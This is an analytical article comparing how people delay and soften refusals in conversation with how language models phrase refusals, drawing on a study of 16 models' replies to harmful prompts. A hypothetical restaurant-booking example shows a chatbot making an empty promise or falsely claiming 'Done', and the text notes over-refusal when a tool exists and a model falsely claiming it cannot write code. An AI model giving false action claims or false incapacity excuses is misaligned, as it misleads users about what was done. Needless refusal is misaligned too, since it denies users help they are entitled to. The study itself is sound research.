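# Do Language Models Delay and Disguise Refusals the Way People Do?

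## How people turn down requests, and what to look for in models

People seldom turn down a request with a bare "no". They pause or open with "well", say something kind about the request and give a reason, and sometimes they never state the refusal at all. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also turn down requests, either because the developer has trained them to refuse harmful ones or because they lack the means, such as a phone line or access to the user's files. Since these models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, one might expect them to decline the way people do. That could waste users' time and, more seriously, lead someone who misses the refusal to keep counting on help they won't get.

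Most of what researchers know about how people delay and disguise refusals comes from conversation analysis, which studies how people organize talk, using detailed transcripts of recorded interaction. *Conversation Analysis* (Goodwin and Heritage, 1990) traces the field to the 1960s and the collaboration of Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson. They recorded ordinary telephone calls and conversations among friends, although Noam Chomsky had by then persuaded many linguists that real talk was too messy to study and that they should work from invented sentences. Their transcripts mark in-breaths, overlaps and silences down to a tenth of a second.

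### Requests and their answers

Much of conversation runs in pairs of turns, which analysts call adjacency pairs. A greeting calls for a greeting, a question for an answer, and a request for a turn that grants or refuses it. *Sequence organization* (Kendrick, Brown and colleagues, 2020) explains that "conditional relevance" links the two turns: once the first is out, the second is due, and people notice if it doesn't come. In one of the paper's recordings, in Mandarin, a teenager asks his mother to save the last of the milk for him. She says nothing. Treating an answer as still due, he asks her instead not to give it to his sister. When she still says nothing, he tries again for an answer by adding a phrase meaning roughly "good or not good?", which Mandarin speakers use mainly for that purpose, and she agrees.

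Refusing a request obstructs what the other person has started and risks offending them. Sacks and Anita Pomerantz, in work from the 1970s onwards, showed that acceptances tend to be short and prompt, while refusals tend to come late, in softened form and with a reason. This asymmetry is called preference organization, and an answer that doesn't go along with the request, invitation or offer before it is called a dispreferred response.

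The terms "preferred" and "dispreferred" mislead newcomers because they have nothing to do with what anyone wants. Schegloff's 1988 paper, *On an Actual Virtual Servo-Mechanism for Guessing Bad News*, reserves them for how turns and sequences are constructed. An invitee who is delighted to have an excuse may still decline in the reluctant style. In *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction*, Schegloff imagined hosts who feel compelled to invite someone they would rather not see, and a guest who would rather stay home. The way invitations work can still bring them together. "No" is also not always the dispreferred answer. Pomerantz found that when people criticize themselves, disagreement is the preferred response, since agreeing would endorse the criticism.

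### Bea accepts and Bea declines

*The Timing and Construction of Preference* (Kendrick and Torreira, 2015) reproduces a telephone call that writers on the subject often cite. In the call, Rose invites Bea twice. Other publications call the women Bella and Ann. The first invitation is vague, with Rose asking why Bea doesn't come and see her sometimes. Bea starts to answer before Rose has finished the last word, and says only "I would like to".

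The second invitation is for that same morning, and Rose offers a cup of coffee with it. Bea gives an "uh-huh" and a breath, then says "Well that's awfully sweet of you" before "I don't think I can make it this morning". After more hesitation she explains that she is running an advertisement in the newspaper and has to stay near the phone. Bea has now accepted one invitation and refused another on the same call, so it is easy to see what the refusal contains that the acceptance doesn't.

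Delay is the most obvious thing people add to a refusal. Its length depends on where the measurement starts and stops. Kendrick and Torreira timed Bea's first audible sound at 151 milliseconds after the end of Rose's invitation, which is quick. Her first word after the breath and the "well" came at 767 milliseconds, and the refusal itself came later still. Much of the delay before the "no" is therefore filled with sounds and words.

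That wording is the preface, the part before the refusal itself. In *Preference Organization*, a review of the field, Pillet-Shore (2017) treats the "well" as a warning that the answer will not be straightforward. With the compliment that follows, Bea thanks Rose for the thought and delays the refusal further. She also qualifies the refusal. "I don't think I can" sounds less certain than "I can't", although Pillet-Shore observes that Bea is leaving nothing open to negotiation.

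The account comes last and gives a reason for not doing what Rose asked. Bea gave no reason when she accepted, and Rose did not need one. But Goodwin and Heritage note that when a speaker refuses without giving an account, the other person commonly tries to get one or draws conclusions from its absence.

Bea also says that she cannot come, rather than that she does not want to. John Heritage described such accounts as having a "no fault" quality. Bea blames an advertisement and a telephone, which implies that the invitation was a good one, the friendship is intact, and she would presumably have come on another day. This makes claims of inability a standard way to refuse, and therefore weak evidence of actual inability. We can't tell from the transcript whether Bea wanted to come or was glad to have an excuse.

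The difference between inability and unwillingness needs more careful treatment with language models. A policy refusal is a model's refusal to do something because it is harmful or forbidden, whether or not the model could do it. An inability statement is a model's plain statement that it cannot do what the user asked. Both can begin with "I can't". When a model answers a request for bomb-making instructions with "I can't help with that", it is using the no-fault wording, much as a reluctant guest might, for something it has been trained not to do. A model without a telephone line that writes "I can't make calls" is making an inability statement. Anyone who sorts replies by the verb alone will count both as the same kind of reply.

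Pomerantz's explanation for the delay, which Goodwin and Heritage set out, is that it lets the other person see a refusal coming and change course. Acceptances come early, which secures the agreeable outcome. In one much-cited recording, a speaker asks whether some place has a good cook and hears nothing for 1.7 seconds. The speaker then tries "Nothing special?", and the other person immediately says "No", which now agrees with the question.

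### Answering with a question

People also delay a refusal by asking a question first. Conversation analysts call a question that comes between a request and its answer an insert question. In an example from Schegloff's 1988 paper, Vicky invites Karen over to watch a play on television. After a short silence, Karen asks whether it is *She Stoops to Conquer*. Vicky says yes, and after another silence Karen remarks that her mother has just asked her to watch it with her. Karen never says "no" or "I can't", so Vicky has to infer the refusal from what Karen says about her mother.

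Questions like Karen's do not always lead to a refusal, even when every early sign points to one. In Schegloff's paper on sequences, a teenager called Bonnie asks Jim, her on-again, off-again boyfriend, to lend her his gun (a BB gun). After a gap of more than a second Jim says "My gun?", and after another gap, "What gun." Bonnie takes this to mean that he has none, but he has several and wants to know which one she means. He asks why she needs a long one and learns that she will be miming to a song from *Annie Get Your Gun* in drama class. He then asks about her acting, and while they are discussing it, tells her she can use the gun.

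Jim asked two types of question. "What gun" clarifies the request, while "Why would you like a really long one" collects information that the decision depends on. Kendrick, Brown and colleagues looked for both types in 12 languages, nearly all unrelated. They found clarifying questions in all 12, but no clear case of the decision-related type in three. Schegloff writes in his textbook *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007) that many insert questions, but not all, have to do with a possible refusal. An observer therefore can't infer much from an insert question alone, and also has to see whether the asker could use the answer and what the asker does once it arrives.

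### What an answer does and how it sounds

Kendrick and Torreira separate the action (whether the answer accepts or refuses) from the turn format (whether it is plain, or delayed and qualified). This section has so far matched plain answers with acceptance and elaborate ones with refusal, though Bonnie's case didn't fit neatly, but any combination can occur. Asked whether Sunday would be all right, a woman called Joyce replies "Yes as far as I know", which is an acceptance in the format of a refusal. Nan, asked whether she wants to go to a carnival, refuses in the plain format typical of an acceptance. She says "Oh no", and adds only after a pause that she is too tired. Pillet-Shore writes that listeners can hear a delayed yes as reluctant and a quick, unexplained no as rude.

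Kendrick and Torreira coded their recordings in two steps that follow from this separation, and their method carries over well to text. They first decided whether each answer was an acceptance or a refusal, ignoring hesitations and "wells". If any part of the turn accepted, however grudgingly, the whole turn counted as an acceptance; otherwise it counted as a refusal. They then looked at the format. If hedges helped decide what counts as a refusal, the finding that refusals contain hedges would be circular. The order of the steps also matters for the classic claim about timing, which held better for formats than for actions.

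### From telephone calls to model output

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. Given half a telephone transcript, for example, it will produce more transcript. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, often starting with sample answers. In preference tuning, people or other AI systems compare candidate answers, and the training moves the model towards the ones they rate higher. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks with a checkable result, such as a sum or a program that must pass tests, and the training strengthens whatever led to a correct or passing result. Any of these stages could affect how a model declines requests. Preference tuning, which uses raters' likings, is unrelated to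 preference organization, which Schegloff stressed is not about likings at all.

If models decline requests as people do, their text should show it in ways a researcher can count. Silence has no direct counterpart in text, but the nearest equivalent is the number of words before the refusal marker, the first expression that actually declines. Bea said seven words before "I don't think I can" and none before "I would like to". A model that followed her pattern would put more words before a refusal than before an acceptance. The comparison with acceptances is essential because some chatbots open nearly every response with a pleasantry, and a "Great question!" that also appears before a recipe is not a sign of reluctance.

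The human pattern yields further predictions:

- Refusals should carry more prefaces than acceptances do, such as thanks, sympathy or praise for the idea, and more qualification of the "I'm not sure I can" sort.
- Some requests that the model cannot serve should draw a question in place of an answer.
- Refusals should come with accounts, and the accounts should cite inability more often than unwillingness, even where the real obstacle is a policy.

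A model that refused by saying only "I can't do that" would show few of the features on this list. Researchers have begun to code model refusals for such features. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), for example, looks for hedges and explanatory prefaces.

The resemblance between models' refusals and people's may be superficial. Bea's "well" gave Rose a chance to step in before the refusal arrived. A chatbot's preface gives the user no such chance, because the model normally completes its reply without waiting for a reaction. The preface may soften the refusal, but it cannot help the user avert it. An insert question gives the turn back to the user, who can then change or drop the request, so it is the only delaying practice that could serve the same purpose in a chat as on the telephone.

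Actual waiting time is a poor substitute for any of these measures. How soon a language model's first words appear depends on the length of the input, the hardware, the server load and the network. Many current models also write out reasoning before the visible answer. A hard request may lengthen that reasoning, so the wait can partly reflect difficulty, but the model is not delaying its answer for the listener's sake. Users may well read meaning into the wait anyway. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people applied conversational norms to machines. In one of the studies it reviews, users of image generators took longer waits to mean that the AI was "thinking harder", and sometimes rated identical output higher as a result.

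### One request, five answers

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to phone a restaurant and move tonight's booking to eight o'clock, but the chatbot can't make calls. It could reply in any of these ways.

| Kind of answer | Possible wording | Where it leaves the user |
|---|---|---|
| Plain inability statement | "I can't make phone calls." | Knows to ring the restaurant |
| Delayed and qualified no | "What a nice plan for the evening! Unfortunately I'm not sure I'm able to place calls from here, so it may be quickest to ring them yourself." | Knows to ring the restaurant, after some reading |
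| Question | "What name is the booking under?" | Supplies the name and expects a call |
| Promise | "I'll ring them this afternoon and let you know." | Waits |
| False action claim | "Done. Your table is now booked for eight." | Turns up at eight |

The first two replies differ in turn format, but both decline the request. The second contains nearly every element of Bea's refusal, and its worst fault is that it makes a fact about the system sound uncertain. Someone who cares about honest models can consider the padding a minor fault.

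With this question, the chatbot neither accepts nor declines the request. The question would be sensible if the assistant had a working phone line, as Jim's "what gun" was. Here no name the user could give would make the call possible, yet the user has reason to think the chatbot is handling the request. Whether such a question is evasive depends on facts about the system that can't be learned from the question itself. How to classify a plain statement of inability depends on such facts too. If the chatbot did have a calling tool, "I can't make phone calls" would be an over-refusal, because the system could have done what the user asked. If it had the tool but declined to use it to phone in a bomb threat, that would be a policy refusal.

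The promise is an empty commitment, meaning that it announces a later action that nothing in the system's tools or runtime can carry out. Under Kendrick and Torreira's rule, it counts as a plain acceptance, with no hedge or account. The false action claim, which states that something has happened when it has not, is even easier to mistake for a yes, because the user has nothing to wait for and no reason to check.

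Goodwin and Heritage describe a systematic bias towards answers that go along with the other person, but the findings about Bea, Karen and the rest concern how people construct a refusal when they refuse. They do not show people claiming to have run errands that they never ran, so a model's false "Done" would not confirm them. Counting hedges and prefaces would not catch that reply either, because it has none. To find a false action claim, a researcher has to compare the reply with a log of what the system did and see that the log contains no call.

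## What recorded telephone calls and text messages show about human delay

Bea's two contrasting answers to Rose can't show how common either kind is. To compare people with language models, we need to know how often people hesitate or open with "well" when they refuse and when they accept. Kendrick and Torreira counted this in 185 telephone calls from collections that conversation analysts often use. They looked for every request, offer, invitation, proposal and suggestion, in which one person asks another to commit to something in the future. After exclusions, they had 195 answers, of which 123 were acceptances and 72 were refusals.

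Few of the refusals contain an outright "no". When Emma tells Nancy she would like her to come down, Nancy replies "You're a real sweetheart", and after a pause says she wishes Emma had a car. When Mark suggests that Joanne call him on Saturday morning, she says she will probably call on Thursday. Both answers count as refusals because neither Nancy nor Joanne accepts. To test the coding, a research assistant with no background in conversation analysis recoded a fifth of the material and agreed with the original coding in 87% of cases. This is a respectable rate, but about one answer in eight is still open to dispute, so small differences between percentages mean little.

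### What an opening "well" is worth

Of the 72 refusals, 21 opened with "well", compared with 6 of the 123 acceptances, so 78% of the answers that opened with "well" were refusals. An opening "um" or "uhm" was a slightly weaker sign of refusal (14 refusals and 7 acceptances, or 67%), and an audible in-breath was weaker still (32 and 21, or 60%). Of the answers with none of the three, 21% were refusals.

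The 78% depends partly on how often people refused in these calls. Refusals were fairly common, at 37%, perhaps because turning down a commitment is easier than leaving a question unanswered. Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues (2023), in *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale*, studied much smaller requests, such as passing a knife in the kitchen, in video recordings from eight languages. People complied about seven times as often as they refused, so 800 answers would include about 100 refusals and 700 acceptances. If these speakers used "well" at the same rates as the telephone callers, about 29 of the refusals and 34 of the acceptances would open with it, and only 46% of the answers opening with "well" would be refusals.

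The same arithmetic applies to models. If a test consists almost entirely of requests that a model can't serve, any opening phrase will seem to predict refusal very well. It is better to compare how often a phrase opens refusals with how often it opens acceptances, because those rates don't depend on the mix of requests. People opened with "well" about six times as often when refusing as when accepting.

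Even so, 51 of the 72 refusals (71%) did not open with "well", so searching the transcripts for the word would miss them.

### Most refusals are not late

The textbook claim about silence fared worse than the claim about "well". Schegloff wrote that the gap before a dispreferred response is "commonly overlong", and illustrated this with gaps of about 300 milliseconds. To check, Kendrick and Torreira timed each answer from the end of the other person's turn to three different points:

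- the first audible sound, even a breath or a click
- the first word, counting "well" and "um" as words
- the first word after any opening "well" or "um", where the answer proper begins.

By the first measure, the most common timing for refusals was about 50 milliseconds earlier than for acceptances. People who are about to refuse often breathe in first, and they can do this while the other person is still finishing. By the second measure, there was almost no difference. Both kinds of answer most often began after about 250 milliseconds, an ordinary gap in conversation. Refusals came later only by the third measure, at around 600 milliseconds against 300 for acceptances, because the typical refuser starts speaking as promptly as the typical accepter but says things like "well" and "um" first.

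Very long gaps were more common before refusals. In a quarter of the refusals (18), the first word came more than 700 milliseconds after the other person finished, compared with 9% of the acceptances (11), so about six in ten of these late answers were refusals. Kendrick and Torreira write at one point that answers this late are refusals "with very few exceptions", but their own percentages don't support a claim that strong. They are more careful when they say that long delays are not typical of refusals, but refusals are typical of long delays.

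This also explains how earlier researchers could find a large average difference. Tanya Stivers and colleagues reported in 2009 that "no"-type answers to yes/no questions came after about 400 milliseconds on average, compared with 75 for "yes"-type answers. A minority of very slow answers can raise an average even when most answers of both kinds come at the same speed.

### Grudging acceptances and flat refusals

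Most of the 11 late acceptances were reluctant. Kendrick and Torreira labelled 36 of the 123 acceptances "qualified". They counted an acceptance as qualified if it depended on a date, another person or some outside condition, if it contained a hedge such as "I think", if the voice sounded unenthusiastic, or if the other person then treated it as not good enough. In one call, Emma offers to help Margy with some bookkeeping after lunch. Margy is silent for just over a second, says "well", pauses again, and then says "okay" in a low, flat voice. Emma immediately asks whether the work has to be done now.

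Eighteen rejections were at the other extreme. These "flat rejections" contained an explicit "no" or its equivalent and nothing to soften it. They were not necessarily rude. When Leslie offers Joy some frozen fruit in return for a favour, Joy replies before Leslie has finished: "Oh Les for goodness sake no I don't want anything". A hesitant refusal might have suggested that Joy did want something in return.

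Sorting the answers by turn format separated the fast from the slow much better than sorting them into yes and no. Flat rejections most often began slightly before the other person had finished. Plain acceptances peaked at 275 milliseconds and ordinary refusals at 325, while qualified acceptances tended to start later than both, peaking at about 500. Based on the percentages in the paper, the 29 answers that came after 700 milliseconds were 17 ordinary refusals, 9 qualified acceptances, 2 plain acceptances and 1 flat rejection. Ninety per cent of the late answers were therefore in the delayed and qualified format, whether they accepted or refused.

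The coders may have unintentionally let timing influence their judgements of format. They ignored the gap itself, but they counted an acceptance as qualified if the other person treated it as insufficient, and a listener may do that partly because the answer was slow. The "ordinary" refusals are also a mixed group, since they include every refusal without an explicit "no". Still, the differences in timing are large, and the flat rejections, where neither problem arises, show the same pattern.

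### The missing rate for questions

Kendrick and Torreira left out 33 sequences that had no single clear gap to measure. In some, the first speaker added something after a silence, and in others the person responding asked a question before answering. Because they give only a combined total for both kinds, their study doesn't show how often people respond to a request with a question.

In other recordings, Rossi and colleagues collected 1,100 occasions on which someone needed help, and only 5 ended with a request for clarification. That count leaves out every case in which someone answered the question and the help followed. Kendrick (2015) timed 169 turns in face-to-face talk that dealt with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding, and found that they most often came after gaps of about 700 milliseconds. Jim took longer than that, more than a second, to ask "My gun?" These figures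 show that a long silence sometimes comes before a question, but not what proportion of requests people normally answer with one.

### Text messages

Text messages are a closer comparison for a chatbot than telephone calls, because so much of telephone talk is breath and tone of voice. Rendle-Short (2015), in *Dispreferred responses when texting*, examined 329 texting interactions and found that when a reply to a request or invitation took more than a minute, it was much more likely to be a "no" than a "yes". The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

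People evidently keep some of the habit when they type, though the delays last minutes rather than fractions of a second. The reason for the delay is harder to know. The texter may be putting off an unwelcome message, checking a diary or working out how to word the apology. Rendle-Short concludes that people send acceptances quickly and delay refusals. The claim about refusals calls for caution, because three-quarters of refusals in the telephone calls weren't late, even though most late answers were refusals.

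The texting result is hard to apply to models because it concerns how long people waited to reply. A count of the words they wrote before the "no" would be a closer match.

### What listeners make of a gap

Listeners draw conclusions from the silence before an answer. In *The interaction of inter-turn silence with prosodic cues in listener perceptions* (Roberts, Francis and Morgan, 2006), participants heard staged telephone calls in which one friend asked for something and the other said "yeah" or "sure" after 0, 600 or 1,200 milliseconds of silence. Participants rated the person answering as less willing with each increase in silence. The length of the "yeah" or "sure" also affected the ratings, mainly when the silence was under a second.

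Roberts and Francis later varied the gap in steps of a tenth of a second. Kendrick and Torreira report that ratings held steady up to 700 milliseconds and dropped between 700 and 800, about where refusals begin to outnumber acceptances in the recorded calls. In *How Long is Too Long?* (2017), Kohtz and Niebuhr put the threshold nearer 600 milliseconds for 28 German listeners, and found that it also mattered whether the pause contained silence, breathing or café noise. In *Judgments Concerning the Valence of Inter-Turn Silence* (2011), Roberts, Margutti and Takano found that longer gaps lowered ratings among speakers of English, Italian and Japanese, although the three groups differed in their overall ratings of willingness.

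Ratings come after the answer, so they can't show what a listener expects during the silence. For *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation*, Bögels, Kendrick and Levinson (2015) recorded electrical activity in the brains of 32 Dutch speakers as they overheard real requests, offers, proposals and invitations, each followed by a gap of 300 or 1,000 milliseconds and then a spliced-in "yes" or "no". After the short gap, "no" produced a larger N400 than "yes". The N400 is a brain response that grows when a word fits poorly with what came before. After the long gap, the difference disappeared. "Yes" didn't become the more surprising answer, though the researchers had thought it might. A second of silence made listeners stop expecting a yes without making them expect a no, which makes sense if late answers split roughly six to four.

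### Delay before a yes

People who have resisted a proposal sometimes pause just before they go along with it. Stokoe and colleagues (2020) reported this in *When delayed responses are productive*, a study of sales calls, mediators' talks with possible clients, police negotiations with people in a suicidal crisis, and suicidal people's calls to the emergency services. They suggest that the pause separates the new answer from the earlier resistance, which lets the person change course without losing too much face.

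These studies describe how this works in particular cases and do not measure how often it happens. It still affects how one should test a model, because users often repeat or rephrase a request after a refusal, and the second answer may not follow the pattern of the first. A test should therefore count first and second answers separately.

### Figures for comparison with models

Several of the telephone counts can be compared with a model's text. So can figures from Rossi and colleagues on the reasons people give when they refuse, which the telephone study did not record. Of 90 refusals, 57 consisted of a reason alone, such as "I'm busy", 10 combined "no" with a reason, and only 6 were a bare "no". The remaining 17 took other forms, including turning away or telling the person to get their own knife.

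| What to count | Refusals | Acceptances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with "well" | 29% | 5% | Kendrick and Torreira |
| Opens with "um" or "uhm" | 19% | 6% | Kendrick and Torreira |
| Explicit "no" or equivalent, unsoftened | 25% | Not applicable | Kendrick and Torreira |
| Acceptance hedged, conditional or grudging | Not applicable | 29% | Kendrick and Torreira |
| Gives a reason | 74% | Almost never | Rossi and colleagues |
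| Contains "no" or equivalent | 18% | Not applicable | Rossi and colleagues |

A chatbot has little reason to write "um", so the gap between the two columns is more useful for comparison than the percentages themselves. A researcher could count uses of "unfortunately" or compliments instead of "well", and check whether the model uses them several times as often when declining as when helping. The figures on reasons can be compared more directly, because a reason is as easy to recognize in writing as in speech.

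Most of these figures also describe people who know each other. Rossi and colleagues chose informal talk among family, friends and neighbours, and left out encounters such as those at a service counter, which are more like a chatbot's work. A model that declines more bluntly than these speakers might still decline much as a booking clerk would.

Neither study separates people who couldn't do what the other person wanted from people who wouldn't. Rossi and colleagues define a refusal as a signal of either inability or unwillingness, and the telephone coding records only whether the answer accepts. The same human percentages therefore have to be the baseline for both a model's policy refusals and its statements of inability, even if people handle the two differently.

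## Sixteen models declining harmful requests

Most research on how models decline concerns policy refusals, because developers test heavily for them. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Ruoxuan Li, Pinqiao Wang and two colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and coded the 3,200 replies for several features that conversation analysts look for when people refuse. The refusals were mostly blunt. Models seldom put an explanation before the "no", apparently never hedged it, and usually called the request wrong.

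The prompts include 132 from SORRY-Bench, a test set of unsafe requests, and 68 from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The prompts cover 14 kinds of harm, from violent crime to defamation and risky professional advice. Four of the 16 models are second runs of other models in the set with step-by-step reasoning switched on, so the study compares 12 distinct models. Reasoning changed the rate of each feature by only 2 percentage points on average.

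### How the researchers coded the replies

Like Kendrick and Torreira, the researchers first classified each reply by what it did, and only then looked at its wording. They ignored what the model said it would do, so a reply that began "I can't help with that" and then supplied the forbidden instructions counted as compliance. Models complied fully or partly with 21% of the prompts, and the provider's filter blocked the reply in another 2% of cases. After excluding these and a few replies that could not be coded, 2,461 refusals remained.

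The researchers then recorded the main reason given for each refusal: incapacity, the company's rules, ethics (including harm and illegality), or no reason. They counted "I can't help with that" as giving no reason because they did not treat "can't" alone as a claim of incapacity.

Finally, they coded the wording, and several of their codes correspond to things people do when they refuse. The shares below for apologies and praise are averages calculated from each model's rate.

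| What the researchers coded | Example from their codebook | Nearest human practice | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal left implicit or indirect | "I don't feel comfortable" | Karen mentioning her mother's invitation | 10% |
| Any reason | "My guidelines won't allow me" | Account | 77% |
| Apology or regret | "I'm afraid that" | Apology | About 22% |
| Hedge | "I may not be able to do it" | Bea's "I don't think I can" | 0% |
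| Explanatory preface | A request-specific explanation, then "I can't" | Delay before the refusal | 3% |
| Praise, thanks or agreement | "That's a good question" | Bea's "awfully sweet of you" | 3–4% |

### Direct refusals with moral reasons

Ninety percent of the refusals included an explicit statement that the model would not or could not do what the user wanted. People are much less direct. Most of the refusals Rossi and colleagues collected gave only a reason and left the other person to infer the refusal.

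Thirteen of the 16 models gave a reason in about nine out of ten refusals, while GPT-4o and the two Llama models gave none in most of theirs. The models' overall rate of 77% is close to people's 74%, but it averages these two very different groups.

The models' reasons also differ from Bea's. They gave ethical reasons in 70% of all refusals, cited company rules in 6% and said they were unable to help in just under 1%. Bea didn't say anything was wrong with the invitation, whereas a model that gives an ethical reason is objecting to the request itself. In about 62% of refusals, the model explicitly called the request harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong.

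Models more often softened refusals by offering something else. They proposed another topic or task in 55% of refusals and supplied a substitute in 39%, such as advice on securing one's own account in response to a request for help hacking someone else's. Some refusals contained both.

The style of refusal varied somewhat with the kind of harm. Models expressed the most sympathy when the prompt concerned suicide or self-harm, although about 40% of those refusals still criticized the request. Sympathy also appeared in unexpected contexts. When asked how to paralyse someone with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and suggested a mental health professional in case the user was thinking about hurting others. The researchers count this as concern for the user but note that it can also sound like an accusation.

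### How far to trust the counts

Two of the researchers independently coded 100 of the replies. They agreed on every action and every reason, and nearly always on wording. But they had refined the codebook together over three practice rounds, so their agreement doesn't show how well an outsider would apply it.

GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. It matched the human labels for action on 95 of the 100 replies, and for reason on 72 of the 77 replies that the humans had called refusals. It matched them less often on whether the model had supplied a substitute (83%).

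Explanatory prefaces were the hardest feature to check because there were so few. GPT-5.5 gave the right label in 74 of the 77 refusals, but a judge that never reported a preface would have scored about as well. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.55, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same replies, missed both prefaces that the humans had found in the refusals it coded, and the one preface it reported was a mistake.

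The 3% is therefore a rough figure, though the human coders also found very few. A larger problem is that the code requires a substantive explanation about the particular request, so a "well" or an "I'm sorry, but" doesn't count, even though both delay the refusal. GPT-4o apologized in 94% of its refusals but scored 1% for prefaces. Nobody counted the words before the refusal, which would have captured both kinds of delay. In GPT-4o's stock reply, only "I'm sorry" comes before "I can't".

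The zero for hedges has a different weakness. The human coders found no hedges in their 77 refusals, so those refusals couldn't be used to test whether GPT-5.5 could spot one. Models can hedge, though. One of the examples used to instruct the judge came from Vicuna-7B, a small, older model, which answered a request for a toxic remark with "Hmmm, that's a good question, but I'm not sure I can answer it" and then apologized.

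The overall pattern held when the researchers later collected new replies from 13 of the models. They used 262 prompts, about half of them new, and the rates differed from the original ones by an average of 3.4 percentage points. However, any consistent error in the coding would have affected both sets of rates.

### What the harmful prompts leave untested

These results contradict the prediction that models will delay and qualify policy refusals as people do when they turn down an invitation. They don't show that models are blunter than people would be in the same position. No one on the recorded telephone calls was asked to help counterfeit money, and the researchers did not put their 200 prompts to human volunteers, who might well have answered many of them with a flat "no".

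Conversation analysis gives a reason to expect this. Hesitating over a request for help with a crime could suggest that the answer was negotiable, just as hesitation from Joy might have suggested that she wanted the frozen fruit. To find out whether models are unusually blunt, a researcher would need people's answers to the same prompts, or models' policy refusals of requests about as innocent as Rose's.

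The study provides even less evidence about inability. The prompts were chosen because they were harmful, and for most of them the obstacle was the model's training, not a missing tool. Only 19 of the 2,461 refusals cited incapacity, and that category includes statements such as "I don't have emotions".

A claim of incapacity may also be an excuse. In another of the judge's examples, Zephyr-7B, an older open model, declined to write a Trojan horse, saying it was "not capable of writing code", although chat models of this kind can write code. This is a policy refusal with a no-fault account, as the human pattern predicts, but such replies were very rare among the 16 models.

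The coding also makes it hard to find replies that replace the request without saying so, which matter for honesty because the user may not notice the change. If a user asks for an insulting speech and the model writes a polite one without comment, the researchers would normally code the reply as an implicit refusal with a substitute supplied. They did not report such replies separately from those that openly declined before offering something else. Silent replacements should fall within the 10% of refusals coded as implicit, since they contain no explicit refusal, but some could have been coded as partial compliance, which made up about 4% of the total.

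The study also had no code for a question asked in place of an answer, so it can't show whether models use insert questions to delay a refusal.

### The decline of the apology

The clearest change over time is a drop in apologies. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, apologized in 94% of its refusals, GPT-5 in 40%, and GPT-5.3, from 2026, in 4%. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 3, which the researchers added for this comparison, apologized in more than 90% of its refusals, Sonnet 3.7 in 40%, and Sonnet 4.6 in none. Each company's trend is based on only three models, and Opus and Sonnet are different product lines, but the drop is too large for coding errors to explain.

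It did not happen everywhere. The rates below, from *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, are for the 12 models without the extra reasoning runs.

| Model | Apologizes | Gives no reason | Calls the request wrong | Refuses implicitly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 92% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 23% | 55% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 9% | 61% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 1% | 88% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 8% | 78% | 4% |
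| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 4% | 82% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 5% | 91% | 5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 25% | 10% | 78% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 77% | 11% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 68% | 10% | 7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 7% | 84% | 31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 18% | 72% | 22% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 models, also from 2024, already refused without apologizing. Qwen3-32B came out a year later and apologized in 61% of its refusals, about four times as often as the smaller model in the same family. A model's developer is therefore a better guide to how often it apologizes than its release date, though even models from one developer can differ widely.

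An apology is also a poor measure of how gentle a refusal is. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbot refusals tend to open apologetically and then raise the moral stakes. Qwen3-32B's figures fit that description. 61% of its refusals contain an apology and 72% criticize the request, so at least 33% do both. GPT-4o apologized far more often and hardly ever criticized the request.

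### How far training can change the form

People did not stop apologizing between 2024 and 2026, so a change in human writing can't explain the decline. The companies' documents show that they had been specifying how refusals should sound, though not always consistently.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers at OpenAI trained a model to apologise when refusing certain requests. For requests that called for a "hard refusal", the ideal reply contained a brief apology and a statement that the model could not comply, with no judgement of the user. A second language model judged whether statements such as "Response contains a short apology" were true of each reply. The researchers combined these judgements into a score and added it to the usual reward for helpfulness, so that training reinforced replies in the approved style.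 When they included more safety prompts in training, refusal style improved more than safety.

These experiments used in-house models and aren't direct evidence about GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's refusals match the recipe closely. The sentence "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request" made up 72% of its refusals that gave no reason. Under the recipe, models also say they can't help when the real obstacle is a policy. The "can't" in these refusals may therefore reflect a developer's rule rather than a habit the model picked up from people like Bea.

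OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 2024, gives "I can't help with that", without an apology, as the ideal answer to a request for shoplifting tips. Later OpenAI models dropped the apology but added moral criticism. OpenAI says in its *GPT‑5.3 Instant* announcement that it toned down "moralizing preambles" in response to user feedback. In the study, GPT-5.3 used almost no explanatory prefaces, but it called the request wrong, either in or after the refusal, in 61% of its refusals, slightly more often than GPT-5.

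Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a collection of the instructions the company places before conversations in the Claude apps, contains similar rules. Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that if it "cannot or will not perform a task", it should say so without apologizing, so the same rule covered inability and policy refusals. People usually explain why they are declining, but in one prompt Anthropic told Claude 3.5 Haiku not to, because explanations sound "preachy and annoying".

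These instructions can't have caused the fall in the study, because they apply only to the apps and the researchers used programming interfaces. But they show what Anthropic wanted, which makes it more likely that the company deliberately trained its models not to apologize. Sonnet 3.7, tested without the instruction about reasons, gave an ethical reason in 89% of its refusals. Meta reports in its Llama 3.1 model card that it rewrote its safety training examples to follow guidelines on tone, which fits those models' short, unapologetic refusals.

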